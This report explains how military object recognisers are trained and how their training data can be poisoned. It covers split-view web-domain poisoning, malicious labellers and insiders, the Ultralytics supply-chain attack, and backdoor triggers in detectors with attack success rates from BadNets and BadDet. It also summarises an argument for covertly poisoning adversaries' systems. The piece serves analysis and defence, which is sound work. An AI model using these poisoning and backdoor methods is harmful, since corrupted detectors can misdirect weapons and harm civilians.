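# Training-data integrity and the reliability of military object recognition under attack

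## How does a military object recogniser work, and what is it trained on?

A military object recogniser is a computer system that finds vehicles, aircraft, ships, buildings or people in images from drones, satellites or radar, and labels each one. Armed forces have long called the technique automatic target recognition. A modern recogniser is built around a neural network called the detector. Engineers train the detector on images in which people have marked and named the objects, rather than programming it with a description of, say, a tank. Errors in those images or labels can carry through to an intelligence report or a weapon, so armies care about training-data integrity, the assurance that images and labels are authentic, correct and unaltered since collection. A detector with flawless training data can still fail if the battlefield looks different from the training images or if an enemy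 tries to deceive it.

### From one image to a decision

A frame from a reconnaissance drone might show a treeline, a dirt road, a civilian car and a tank half hidden under branches. The detector receives it as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Software usually shrinks the frame to a fixed size before the detector processes it. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, used images of 320 by 320 pixels. At that size, a tank that spans 2% of the frame's width would be about six pixels wide, so developers of aerial systems often cut a large image into tiles instead of shrinking the whole image.

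The grid then passes through a long series of filters. The early filters respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to combinations, such as a row of road wheels or a barrel against a hull. The output is a list of detections, each with a box (four numbers that fix a rectangle in the image), a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For this frame, the list might contain a tank at 0.83, a car at 0.64, and a fallen tree trunk mislabelled "tank" at 0.31. The developer or the user sets a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and software drops every entry below it. This removes the tree trunk, but it would also remove a real tank that scored 0.45.

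Finding an object and naming it are different tasks, and a detector can fail at either one alone. It may draw a box in the wrong place, draw too many boxes, draw none, or put the wrong label on a well-placed box. A confidence score of 0.83 for "tank" means an 83% chance that the object is a tank only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often it is right.

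The system around the detector determines how the surviving boxes are used. An analyst sees the tank inside a coloured rectangle on a screen and can reject the detection or compare it with other intelligence. On an attack drone, guidance software steers by the position of the box, and there may be only seconds left and no radio link through which anyone could reject the detection.

### How developers train and score a detector

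To train a detector, people first draw boxes around objects in images and label each box. A program then runs the images through the network, measures how far the network's boxes and labels differ from the human ones, and adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many thousands of times. The detector ends up using whatever in the images predicts the label, which may include things nobody intended, such as snow if every tank in the training set stands on it.

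Most developers take a pretrained model, which someone has already trained on general images, and fine-tune it, meaning they continue the training on a smaller set of their own. MS COCO, a Microsoft dataset widely used to train off-the-shelf detectors, has 328,000 images of everyday scenes with 2.5 million labelled objects. Liezenga and colleagues assembled a military set, MilCivVeh, with 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. They fine-tuned two pretrained detectors from the YOLO family on it for 30 passes through the data. Despite the small dataset, the detectors scored about 94% and 95% on clean test images. But the vehicles in MilCivVeh are large in the frame, and the researchers call the set limited in realism and diversity, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would recognise a tank six pixels wide.

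Those scores are F1 scores, which combine two simpler measures. Suppose the test images contain 100 vehicles and the detector outputs 90 boxes. A box counts as correct if its label matches and it overlaps a human-drawn box well enough; a common rule asks that the overlap be at least half the area the two boxes cover together. Say 72 boxes pass. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found:

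$$P=\frac{72}{90}=80\%,\qquad R=\frac{72}{100}=72\%,\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\approx 76\%$$

Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision. Researchers therefore often report mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision over the whole range of thresholds and averages the result across classes.

The false-alarm rate is defined less consistently. It can mean false boxes per image, per hour of video or per square kilometre, or the share of harmless objects that a model labels as targets. The choice matters a great deal when targets are rare. A detector might find 80% of tanks and make one false alarm per 100 frames. On a test set of 10,000 frames with a tank in each, it yields 8,000 correct boxes and 100 false ones, a precision of 99%. Over 10,000 frames of ordinary countryside with 50 tanks in total, the same detector yields 40 correct boxes and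 100 false ones, a precision of 29%.

### Three military uses

The best-known Western system that contains a recogniser is the Maven Smart System, which the US data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. A Pentagon memo of March 2026 made it a program of record and pushed for its adoption across all US military branches by September. According to Military Times, Maven brings satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar data and signals intelligence into one interface, classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. It therefore does much more than recognise objects, and a wrong target can also enter it through an outdated database entry. Former officials gave this explanation for the strike on a school at Minab in Iran.

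On drones, a recogniser can help steer the weapon itself over its last stretch, where jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. This is called terminal guidance. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, describes two common arrangements. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone corrects its own path in the final stage. In the other, the drone enters a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". A drone that loses the target its operator chose will probably miss, but one that searches alone may attack whatever it has mislabelled.

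Accounts differ on how often drones operate without a person, possibly because they date from different months. In March 2026, every Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times left the final strike decision to a human operator. In November, Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* relayed a New York Times report that most AI-equipped drones still needed human confirmation, but that Russia and Ukraine had each used a limited number of fully autonomous ones.

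The third use is recognition in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A SAR sensor sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes while its aircraft or satellite moves. A computer combines echoes from many points along the path as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives far finer detail than the real antenna could. The radar provides its own illumination and its pulses pass through cloud, so it works at night and in bad weather. The result resembles a grainy black-and-white photograph, but brightness shows how strongly a surface sends the pulse back, regardless of its colour. A metal corner on a turret appears bright, while a smooth road reflects the pulse away and appears dark. Turning the vehicle a few degrees may rearrange its bright points. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026) argue that SAR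 needs especially robust models because the images are very noisy and the range between faint and strong echoes is huge.

Much of the public research on radar recognisers relies on one dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed it. It contains SAR images of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and other military vehicles, taken from several angles. Scharf and colleagues used its eight main classes, shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and split them at random into 6,626 for training and 2,840 for testing. Their model identified the vehicle correctly in 99.05% of the test images.

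That figure is less impressive than it looks. Every MSTAR vehicle sits in the centre of its image, so a model doesn't have to find the vehicle before naming it. A random split also puts images from the same collection in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than one using images from a new place or season. Models trained on MSTAR also often learn to tell vehicles apart by the ground around them, according to Scharf and colleagues. They measured how much each pixel contributed to their own model's decisions and confirmed that it relied mostly on the vehicle.

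### Where the training images come from

Civilian developers can gather pictures from the internet. For example, VOC2007, a standard benchmark, consists of 9,963 photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr. Nobody uploads comparable collections of a rival army's current vehicles, seen from above, in infrared and under camouflage nets. Armed forces that own such images tend to keep them secret, and labelling them takes people who can tell one armoured vehicle from another. Liezenga and colleagues built the MilCivVeh dataset from public online material because they had nothing better. They say that building military detectors without open datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

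Developers therefore turn to other sources, each of which has drawbacks. Open datasets and pretrained models save years of work, but strangers made them, and their provenance (the record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it) may be incomplete. Rendering software can produce synthetic images of a 3D vehicle model in any weather and from any angle, with perfect labels at no extra cost, but the detector may learn visual features of the rendering along with those of the vehicle. Footage from a real war avoids that problem, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that no laboratory, simulation or peacetime exercise can replicate the data Ukraine has collected.

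Ukraine's policy on that material changed quickly. Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, said in Reuters' *Ukraine sees 'priceless' digital battlefield data trove as key to West's support* (2025) that Kyiv was "very careful" about sharing it. In March 2026, when Fedorov was defence minister, the cabinet adopted a resolution that opened the data to Ukrainian companies and foreign partners for training models. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights.

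Two platforms now give companies access to Ukraine's training data. Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukrainian state bodies created with Palantir, concentrates on visual and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. More than 100 Ukrainian companies were using it in June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Avengers Labs is larger, with 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones, mostly from Ukraine's DELTA battle-management system. Ukrainian firms must show that they have no ties to Russia and face no sanctions. Britain became the first foreign partner in August 2026, and Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported that the British government was inviting up to a dozen companies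 to submit proposals. Denmark followed on 18 November, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Companies pay nothing, but they must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian military. Three of the resulting products are already used in combat, according to *Україна відкрила союзникам доступ до унікальної бази даних із фронту*, from the news site Главком.

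The ministry refers to 5 million frames, but some press accounts call them videos. The difference is large because one minute of video contains more than a thousand frames, and most of them look nearly alike.

The terms of access also matter for data integrity. Ukraine anonymises the images, releases them after a delay and does not let partners download them. According to Головне в Україні, in *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, companies do not view the footage directly; their models train on it inside an isolated computing environment. These restrictions protect soldiers and secrets, but they probably also mean that a British or Danish developer cannot check the labels and has to trust Ukraine's checks. Kyiv Post reported in June 2026 that a commercial supplier, the US firm Enabled Intelligence, was offering more than 500,000 hours of labelled Ukrainian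 video without disclosing where it came from, so buyers would have to trust the company about its origin.

The ministry claims that a system trained on the archive detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. Calculating this figure, known as recall, requires knowing how many targets the system missed, but the ministry describes no test method. It also gives no false-alarm rate. According to Fakti.bg, the head of a company that trained a combat model on the platform put false signals during training below 5%. It is unclear what that percentage is measured against, and performance in training is a poor guide to performance at the front.

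### Three ways to fail

If the detector draws no box around the tank in the drone frame, the cause may be corrupted training data. Careless workers may have labelled tanks as trucks, or an enemy may have deliberately altered the images or labels, which is called data poisoning. The most discussed form of data poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the image contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger.

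A detector can also fail without any tampering, for example if its developers trained it on summer images and the drone is flying over snow. This is distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it processes in use.

The third possibility is an evasion attack, in which an enemy leaves the training alone and changes what the finished detector receives. One method is an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to make the detector miss or mislabel an object. In all three cases the operator sees a treeline with no box, but the remedies differ. Adding winter images can help a detector that fails in snow but won't remove a backdoor, which calls for cleaning the dataset. The cases can overlap. A backdoor needs both poisoned training data and a trigger on the battlefield, and a camouflage net that an enemy hung to fool human eyes may confuse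 a detector because the training images contained no such nets.

Deliberate attacks depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its architecture and weights, and can calculate how changing any pixel would affect the output. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most submit images and observe the results. However, a black-box attacker can develop an attack on a substitute model, because, as Alhajjar (2022) explains in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an input designed to confuse one model can trigger similar behaviour in another. If an army has fine-tuned a public pretrained model, its opponent can download the same model and practise on it. An opponent who recovers an intact drone may also obtain the detector itself.

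## Where can training data be corrupted?

An opponent who recovers a drone gets a detector that has already been trained. To corrupt its training data, the opponent has to act earlier, between the camera and the computer that trains the network. Some methods require a recruited insider, but others can be carried out with a credit card or a tin of paint. The table lists seven methods, with a safeguard that an army can apply at each stage and what would still get past it.

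| Stage | What the attacker needs | Safeguard | What still gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Control of the scene, or of the link from the sensor | Encrypted links | Staged or specially marked vehicles |
| Scraping | Ownership of a website that hosts some of the images | File fingerprints recorded at first collection | Images that were bad from the start |
| Labelling | A job as a labeller, or a hold over someone who has one | Vetting and second opinions | Plausible errors by a vetted person |
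| Storage | A login or a network breach | Access controls, isolated networks | Changes by an authorised insider |
| Pretrained models | An account on a model-sharing site | Approved publishers | A model trained on poisoned data by an honest publisher |
| Software libraries | The publisher's password or build system | Fixed, checked versions | Code that was malicious when the army approved it |
| Retraining on combat footage | Vehicles in front of the army's cameras | Isolated training, human review | Whatever the enemy chose to show |

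### What the enemy lets the camera see

An attacker can tamper with images on their way from the sensor to the archive. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of security in self-driving cars, lists such interception among the ways to poison a vision system. The attacker needs access to the link, and good encryption should prevent the tampering.

An enemy who controls what gets photographed can corrupt training data without access to the files. The trade news site ExecutiveGov relays an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which adversaries manipulate how vehicles look in the images used to train a target recogniser. They could do this by editing the images or by painting the vehicles. Suppose an army fixes the same pale panel to the roof of every tank it parks in the open, and foreign satellites photograph those tanks for years.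 The images are genuine, the labellers correctly write "tank", and nobody alters the files afterwards. A detector trained on them may still come to rely on the panel, because the panel predicts the label so well. If the army removes the panels when a war starts, the detector may then miss the tanks.

The same thing can happen by accident. In FedScoop's *Army looks to block data 'poisoning' in facial recognition, AI*, MaryAnne Fields of the US Army Research Office described a face database in which a man called Frank wears a hat in every picture of him. A model trained on it may identify every man in a hat as Frank, or fail to recognize Frank without one. Fields called such patterns natural triggers. An enemy could exploit this one by wearing a hat, without tampering with the training data.

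Staged images fully meet the definition of training-data integrity, and even a perfect provenance record wouldn't expose them. The best protection is probably to collect varied images of the same vehicles, taken in different years and places and with different sensors, including some that the enemy didn't expect anyone to take. But Fields pointed out that a larger database also gives an adversary more opportunity to insert poisoned data, so the army has to balance the two risks.

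Staging is also risky for the enemy, who has to guess which images the other side will use and keep up the disguise in most of them. ExecutiveGov says adversaries may try it but reports no known cases.

### Images fetched from the web

Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and every developer must download the images separately. Maintainers publish them this way because of copyright, privacy and storage costs. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million captioned images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider could exploit this arrangement cheaply.

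Each picture on the list is hosted on a web domain. If the owner stops paying for the domain, it expires, and anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address, while the list keeps the old caption. The researchers call this attack split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the list saw one image and everyone who downloads from the same address later gets another. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

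The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and answered every request with an error message instead of poisoned data. They logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned. To measure the possible damage, they swapped 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and used it to train a model that matches images to captions. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

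That result is alarming for so little poisoned data, but its scope is narrow. The 1,000 images needed captions that suited the attack, and the researchers budgeted $1,000 for the domains that hosted them, so the 60% result would cost more than $60. The attack also targeted one particular picture. The experiment didn't test the harder task of making a detector miss a type of tank from every angle.

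The maintainers of six of the datasets now provide a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check these hashes to the most popular download tool. However, the check also rejects harmless changes, and websites constantly resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who enforced the check would be left with a third of the dataset.

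Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Developers also still rebuild image sets from old addresses. *Theia* (2026) describes how its developers recovered 100,000 images from Incidents1M, another dataset published as a list of links. Their software checks that each file arrived complete, but a substituted picture would pass that check. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". The report draws on a conference talk by Will Pearce, one of Carlini's co-authors, so it is not independent confirmation.

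Military recognisers are exposed to these attacks mainly through downloaded pretrained models, whose makers may have used web-scale data. An army's own drone and radar images never pass through an expired domain. Split-view poisoning is also little threat to a small dataset such as MilCivVeh, which Liezenga and colleagues gathered and labelled themselves, provided that they trained on the same files they labelled.

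### Labellers, administrators and other insiders

An attacker can corrupt training data during labelling, where the attack looks like ordinary work. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), describes how a malicious worker on a crowdsourcing platform can choose which images to mislabel and label the rest honestly. Most platforms combine several workers' answers on the assumption that workers are reliable, so a few who coordinate can outvote the others on the images they target.

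Hershkovitz cites a study in which 25–35% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked suspicious or unreliable, and infers that a coordinated group of malicious annotators making up 3–5% of the total could significantly alter a model. The study is good evidence that platforms let in bad workers, but it doesn't show how well a coordinated attack would work. That depends on how many people label each image and how the platform settles disagreements.

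Armies can restrict labelling to vetted staff, but vetting people does not check the bounding boxes and labels they produce. Software also does part of the labelling. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven's users validate labels that other Maven AI systems have produced. If those labels are later used for training, any wrong label that an analyst accepted in a hurry enters the data as human-validated.

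Once the images are in storage, an outsider has to break in to alter them, but an administrator or engineer already has access. Hershkovitz points to the scripts that clean, resize and transform images before training as a particularly good place to hide tampering, since the changes blend in with legitimate processing. A hash of the original file wouldn't reveal them, because that file would still be intact.

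Ukraine's isolated training environment is a strong safeguard against foreign partners and their employees, but it offers less protection against the people who run it. Hershkovitz concedes that privileged insiders can bypass all technical safeguards, and recommends adding strict access controls and monitoring of staff behaviour. ExecutiveGov reports that a 2025 information sheet from CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, recommends verifying where data comes from when it is collected and running quality controls. It is unclear whether defence contractors follow this advice.

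### Models and software from outside

A developer who starts from a pretrained model inherits any corruption in it. Hershkovitz writes that defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public models, so an attacker can reach a classified system without breaching a classified network. The attacker can upload a poisoned model to a public site under a name almost identical to a trusted model's, or edit a web page that lists models so that its link leads to the attacker's copy.

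An army can defeat both by keeping a list of approved publishers and checking each file's hash. But if the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned images, the file will still match its hash. The army usually can't inspect those images, and a person can't tell what the training data contained by reading the millions of numbers that make up a network's weights.

Attackers can also tamper with the code used to train a detector, and they have succeeded in doing so. Ultralytics publishes a widely used library for training and running YOLO detectors, the family that Liezenga and colleagues fine-tuned. In December 2024, attackers inserted malicious code into four releases of the library on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software.

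PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces two separate break-ins at the Ultralytics project. The attackers first corrupted a cache of reusable files that the project's automated build system used to assemble each release, so the malicious code appeared in the finished package but not in the public source code. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first bad version went up on 4 December and stayed available for about 12 hours, and a second was available for about an hour. On 7 December the attackers published two more directly, using an old access token that the project had never revoked. OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) reports that the code downloaded and ran a cryptocurrency miner whenever a user loaded a YOLO model.

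The first two packages carried valid PyPI provenance signatures because they came from Ultralytics' own build system, so an army that accepted any correctly signed release would have installed them. The last two had no signatures, but installation tools did not yet check for them. Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack appeared to have bypassed PyPI's signing system. PyPI and William Woodruff, an engineer at a firm that helped build the system, rejected this, according to the security company Socket.

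Nobody has reported that the attackers altered any images, labels or model weights, so the incident was not data poisoning. It matters because the attackers could run code on machines that train object detectors, and the same access would often have let them change a dataset. A few hundred changed labels would also be much harder to notice than a cryptocurrency miner, which is likely to draw attention because it slows the computer down.

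PyPI has since added a system, described in August 2025, that detects expired domains and stops trusting email addresses that belong to them. In 2022, attackers hijacked a Python package by re-registering its maintainer's lapsed email domain, as bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth* recounts. Carlini and colleagues exploited the same weakness with pictures. PyPI also advises developers to install exact versions with known checksums instead of the newest release. A military team that did this on an isolated network would probably have escaped the Ultralytics miner, which had to be downloaded from the internet. These precautions would have given less protection against malicious code contained entirely in the package.

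### Footage from the war itself

Armies retrain object-recognition models on combat footage because the enemy keeps changing how its vehicles look. This gives the enemy a regular way to influence the training set without hacking. Russian crews at least partly control what Ukrainian drones film, and the frames may later become training data.

The restrictions that Ukraine has made public mostly control who can access the data and what they can learn from it. They do little about what Russian units show to the camera, though Ukraine may have other checks that it doesn't publish. Reviewers can discard strange-looking footage, but a tank under an unfamiliar cage or net also looks strange, and the detector most needs to be trained on such examples.

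Hershkovitz's clearest example of a system that learned from hostile input is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. Tay adapted to its conversations on Twitter, and within 16 hours a coordinated group of users had it producing racist messages. When developers retrain a recogniser in batches and people review the labels, its owners have far more time to notice corrupted data, though that time shrinks as armies retrain more often.

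The Brennan Center, a US legal research institute, notes that Maven searches material from data brokers and social media as well as military sensors. A false post among these live inputs could mislead the trained system immediately, but it would poison the training data only if someone later used it to train a model.

### Who would poison a recogniser?

Hershkovitz's list of possible attackers includes states, their contractors, insiders, commercial rivals, criminals and activists. States have the clearest reason to attack a military recogniser. An article from NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, urges a race for "analytic superiority", which includes building powerful models while degrading an adversary's ability to do so. The Ultralytics attackers, by contrast, had access to machines that train detectors but used it to mine cryptocurrency.

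Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2025) that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of adversaries such as China and Russia, so that their drones might misidentify American vehicles. The legal basis would be Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress for covert action. Conti thinks recruiting an engineer inside the enemy's programme would be the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest.

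Conti concedes that adversaries could retaliate in kind, and that the United States is particularly exposed because its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. He also concedes that an enemy might keep using a damaged system if it was still destructive enough, and blame the United States when it killed civilians. As a remedy, he proposes designing the poison to act only in clearly defined military situations. He would also apply the principles of distinction and proportionality from the law of armed conflict, even in peacetime, when he considers them not legally binding.

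This remedy requires more control than a poisoner is likely to have, because the poisoner doesn't decide where the enemy will use the model or who else will train on the same data. A detector that overlooks an American truck may do no further harm, but one that confuses trucks with something else can send a weapon to the wrong place. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that militaries have an incentive to mix their own data with commercial and open sources, so an operation meant only to fool a targeting system can cause economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation.

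It is also legally unsettled whether the United States would share responsibility if an enemy weapon poisoned under Conti's plan hit a house. Conti treats blame for such a strike mainly as a risk to America's reputation. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack*, an earlier article on countermeasures against military AI, Kwik calls the side that activates the AI system the deployer and the side that made the countermeasure the adversary. He avoids "attacker" and "defender" because those roles may shift with the circumstances. Research on escalation is thin as well. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, observes that little attention has gone to how disrupting AI systems could threaten strategic stability.

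The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, although the consequences may be greater. This view fits the Ultralytics case, in which attackers exploited a poorly secured build system and a forgotten token. It fits the tank with the panel on its roof less well, because there is no intrusion for a cyber defender to find.

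### Has anyone poisoned a fielded military recogniser?

Broad searches of public reporting turn up no confirmed case of poisoning in a military recogniser, though a dedicated search of incident files, contract disputes and sources in more languages might find one. Hershkovitz presents four prominent real-world cases of poisoning, and none involves a military recogniser. Two are the chatbot Tay and a pro-Russian network that seeds the web with propaganda. The other two are research demonstrations: the Wikipedia and LAION work by Carlini and colleagues, and a study of models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

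The memorandum's chapter on military systems also relies on an experiment in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign and a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. This was an evasion attack on a model whose training had not been corrupted. FedScoop describes a poisoning version, in which researchers at New York University trained a network to make the same mistake whenever a stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it.

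The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. Carlini and colleagues looked for earlier attacks through expired domains and found none, but such traces are hard to find even in public data. About 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed within months of its release, nobody had kept the original files for comparison, and the researchers could sample only a few thousand of the 4.1 million domains. Outsiders cannot search military archives at all. An army that found poisoned data would have good reason to keep quiet, and so would the attacker, who might want to use the same route again.

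Poisoning is also easy to mistake for ordinary failure. Hershkovitz notes that analysts often have no easy way to check a satellite classifier's output against conditions on the ground, so a poisoned one could run undetected for months. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article presents the incident as a danger of combining disparate data and doesn't allege sabotage, but planted false data could have caused a near miss that looked the same from the outside.

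Another possible reason for the lack of reported poisoning attacks is that poisoning requires an enemy to act months or years ahead, often without knowing which dataset or detector the other side will field. A camouflage net or a jammer works the same day.

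## What does poisoned data do to a detector?

A detector trained on poisoned data has to pass the developer's tests and make the attacker's intended error later, perhaps years later, whereas a camouflage net only has to fool the sensor above it. An attacker who merely ruins a detector gains little, because the developer will see the poor scores and start again.

### The attacker's problem

Suppose a developer owns a training set $D$ of $N$ labelled images. An attacker secretly alters some of them, which turns the set into $D'$, and the developer then trains on $D'$ in the ordinary way. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, the paper that introduced backdoors for object detectors, gave their imagined attacker no other access to the training process. The attacker's aim can be written as

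$$\max_{D'}\ \mathrm{ASR}(F_{D'})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\text{altered images}}{N}\le p,\qquad S(F_{D'})\ge S(F_{D})-\delta$$

$F_D$ is the detector trained on the clean set, and $F_{D'}$ is the one trained on the poisoned set. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured on images that contain the trigger, while $S$ is a score on clean test images, such as F1 or mAP. $\delta$ is the small drop in $S$ that the attacker can tolerate, as long as the developer attributes it to an ordinary bad training run. The poisoning rate has a limit, $p$, because each altered image takes work and raises the risk that a reviewer opens one.

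### How a network learns the wrong lesson

The crudest form of poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the labels on training images, so that some tanks are labeled "truck". If the attacker flips labels at random, the detector gets worse at telling tanks from trucks in general, and tests on correctly labeled images will reveal the problem.

In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct and the attacker changes the pixels, usually too slightly for a person to notice. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which other researchers put a trigger pattern in the background of training images, where no box belongs. The detector learned to associate the pattern with empty background and later ignored some objects that carried it.

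An attacker can plant a backdoor with altered labels, altered pixels or both. Dunnett and colleagues trace the idea to *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, also the source of the stop sign with the Post-it note. In that attack, the attacker stamps a small patch on some of the training images and changes their labels to one target class. The trained classifier then labels ordinary images correctly but puts almost any image with the patch into the target class.

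The patch works because a network learns to use whatever best predicts the label. In a set of 1,000 images of tanks, cars and trucks, for example, 100 might carry a small chequered square and the label "truck", whatever they show. A tank's shape predicts the label only in the clean images, while the square predicts "truck" every time it appears. The square also looks much the same in every image, whereas tanks vary with angle, distance and mud, so the network needs few filters to detect it. The easiest way to fit all 1,000 images is to learn the ordinary rules and add an exception for the square. Clean test images contain no square, so the exception never applies and the test score hardly changes.

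Scharf and colleagues demonstrated this kind of shortcut on the MSTAR radar images. They changed one background pixel in every image so that its brightness matched the vehicle's class, with about 0.8 for the first type of vehicle, 0.7 for the second, and so on down to 0.1. Their model partly learned to rely on that pixel instead of the vehicle, so it identified 99.3% of vehicles in test images with the same alteration but only 92.68% in the original test images.

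A stronger version added a barely visible speckle to the whole background, with a different pattern for each class, and left the vehicle itself unchanged. On 2,840 test images, the model trained on this data made 4 errors when the images were altered in the same way (99.86% accuracy) and 506 when they were clean (82.18%). The model trained on untouched data made 27.

This is a digital counterpart of the panel on the tank's roof, because the model fails when the clue is missing. The usual way of testing would not reveal the problem, since a developer who set aside part of a tampered archive as test images would measure 99.86%. But Scharf and colleagues altered every image, so the experiment doesn't show how few altered images would be enough. Their model is also a classifier rather than a detector. It is a tensor network, a compact alternative to a neural network that comes from quantum physics.

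### Four ways to corrupt a list of boxes

A backdoor can only make a classifier's one answer per image wrong, but it can corrupt a detector in more ways because a detector outputs a list of boxes. Chan and colleagues defined four attack goals and tested them on two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, with everyday photographs. Their trigger was a small chessboard pattern and the target class was "person". The ranges below cover both detectors and the different photo collections. The last column gives the attack success rate after the researchers trained the poisoned detectors further on clean images from another collection.

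| Goal | False labels in the training set | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | An extra "person" box around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| Local mislabelling | "Person" on each object with a trigger | 30% | 59–88% | 18% |
| Global mislabelling | "Person" on every object in the image | 30% | 47–76% | 14–15% |
| Disappearance | No box on a person with a trigger | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

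The easiest attack is to make the detector report an object that isn't there, since it only has to memorise the trigger pattern. To hide a person, the detector must learn to let the trigger cancel everything else that looks like a person. A pattern can also hide an object by covering part of it, so Chan and colleagues tested the same triggers on unpoisoned detectors, and fewer than 5% of the objects disappeared.

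A confidence threshold offers little protection. The false persons had an average confidence above 0.95, higher than many real objects get. The average confidence for hidden persons fell from above 0.75 to below 0.22, so a user would have to lower the threshold a long way to detect them.

The fine-tuning results matter to any army that starts from a pretrained model. The attack that creates false objects survived fine-tuning almost intact, and the one that makes objects disappear survived fairly well, but most of the mislabelling was lost. Chan and colleagues explain that mislabelling also depends on what the detector has learned about the object, which the new images changed. After fine-tuning, the trigger still caused the detector to label 38% of cars as persons, but only 5% of televisions, a class that the two photo collections define differently. It is unclear how far these results apply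 to military use, because "person" was a class in both collections, whereas MS COCO has no class for tanks.

Later researchers often merge the two kinds of mislabelling, as in *ODPure* (2026), which lists misclassification, disappearance and generation of objects. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) cites an attack called Detector Collapse, in which a single backdoor can cause all three across the whole scene. The literature on detectors is much thinner than the literature on classifiers. *DETOUR* (2026) attributes this to the more complex task, since a detector has to locate objects as well as name them.

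Some published success rates also make the attacks look more effective than they are. Dunnett and colleagues repeated several attacks and checked what else the detector reported. On MS COCO, BadDet's local mislabelling succeeded more than 99% of the time with all three detectors they tried. But in 45–76% of cases the detector also reported the true class, so the same object had two boxes with different labels. An analyst might well be suspicious of a vehicle marked both "tank" and "truck", but guidance software might just follow the higher score.

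Some researchers judge disappearance attacks by the fall in mAP, which can overstate their success because mAP also drops when a detector draws duplicate or misplaced boxes. One such attack cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on triggered images to below 4%, although only 44% of the objects had disappeared from the detector's output.

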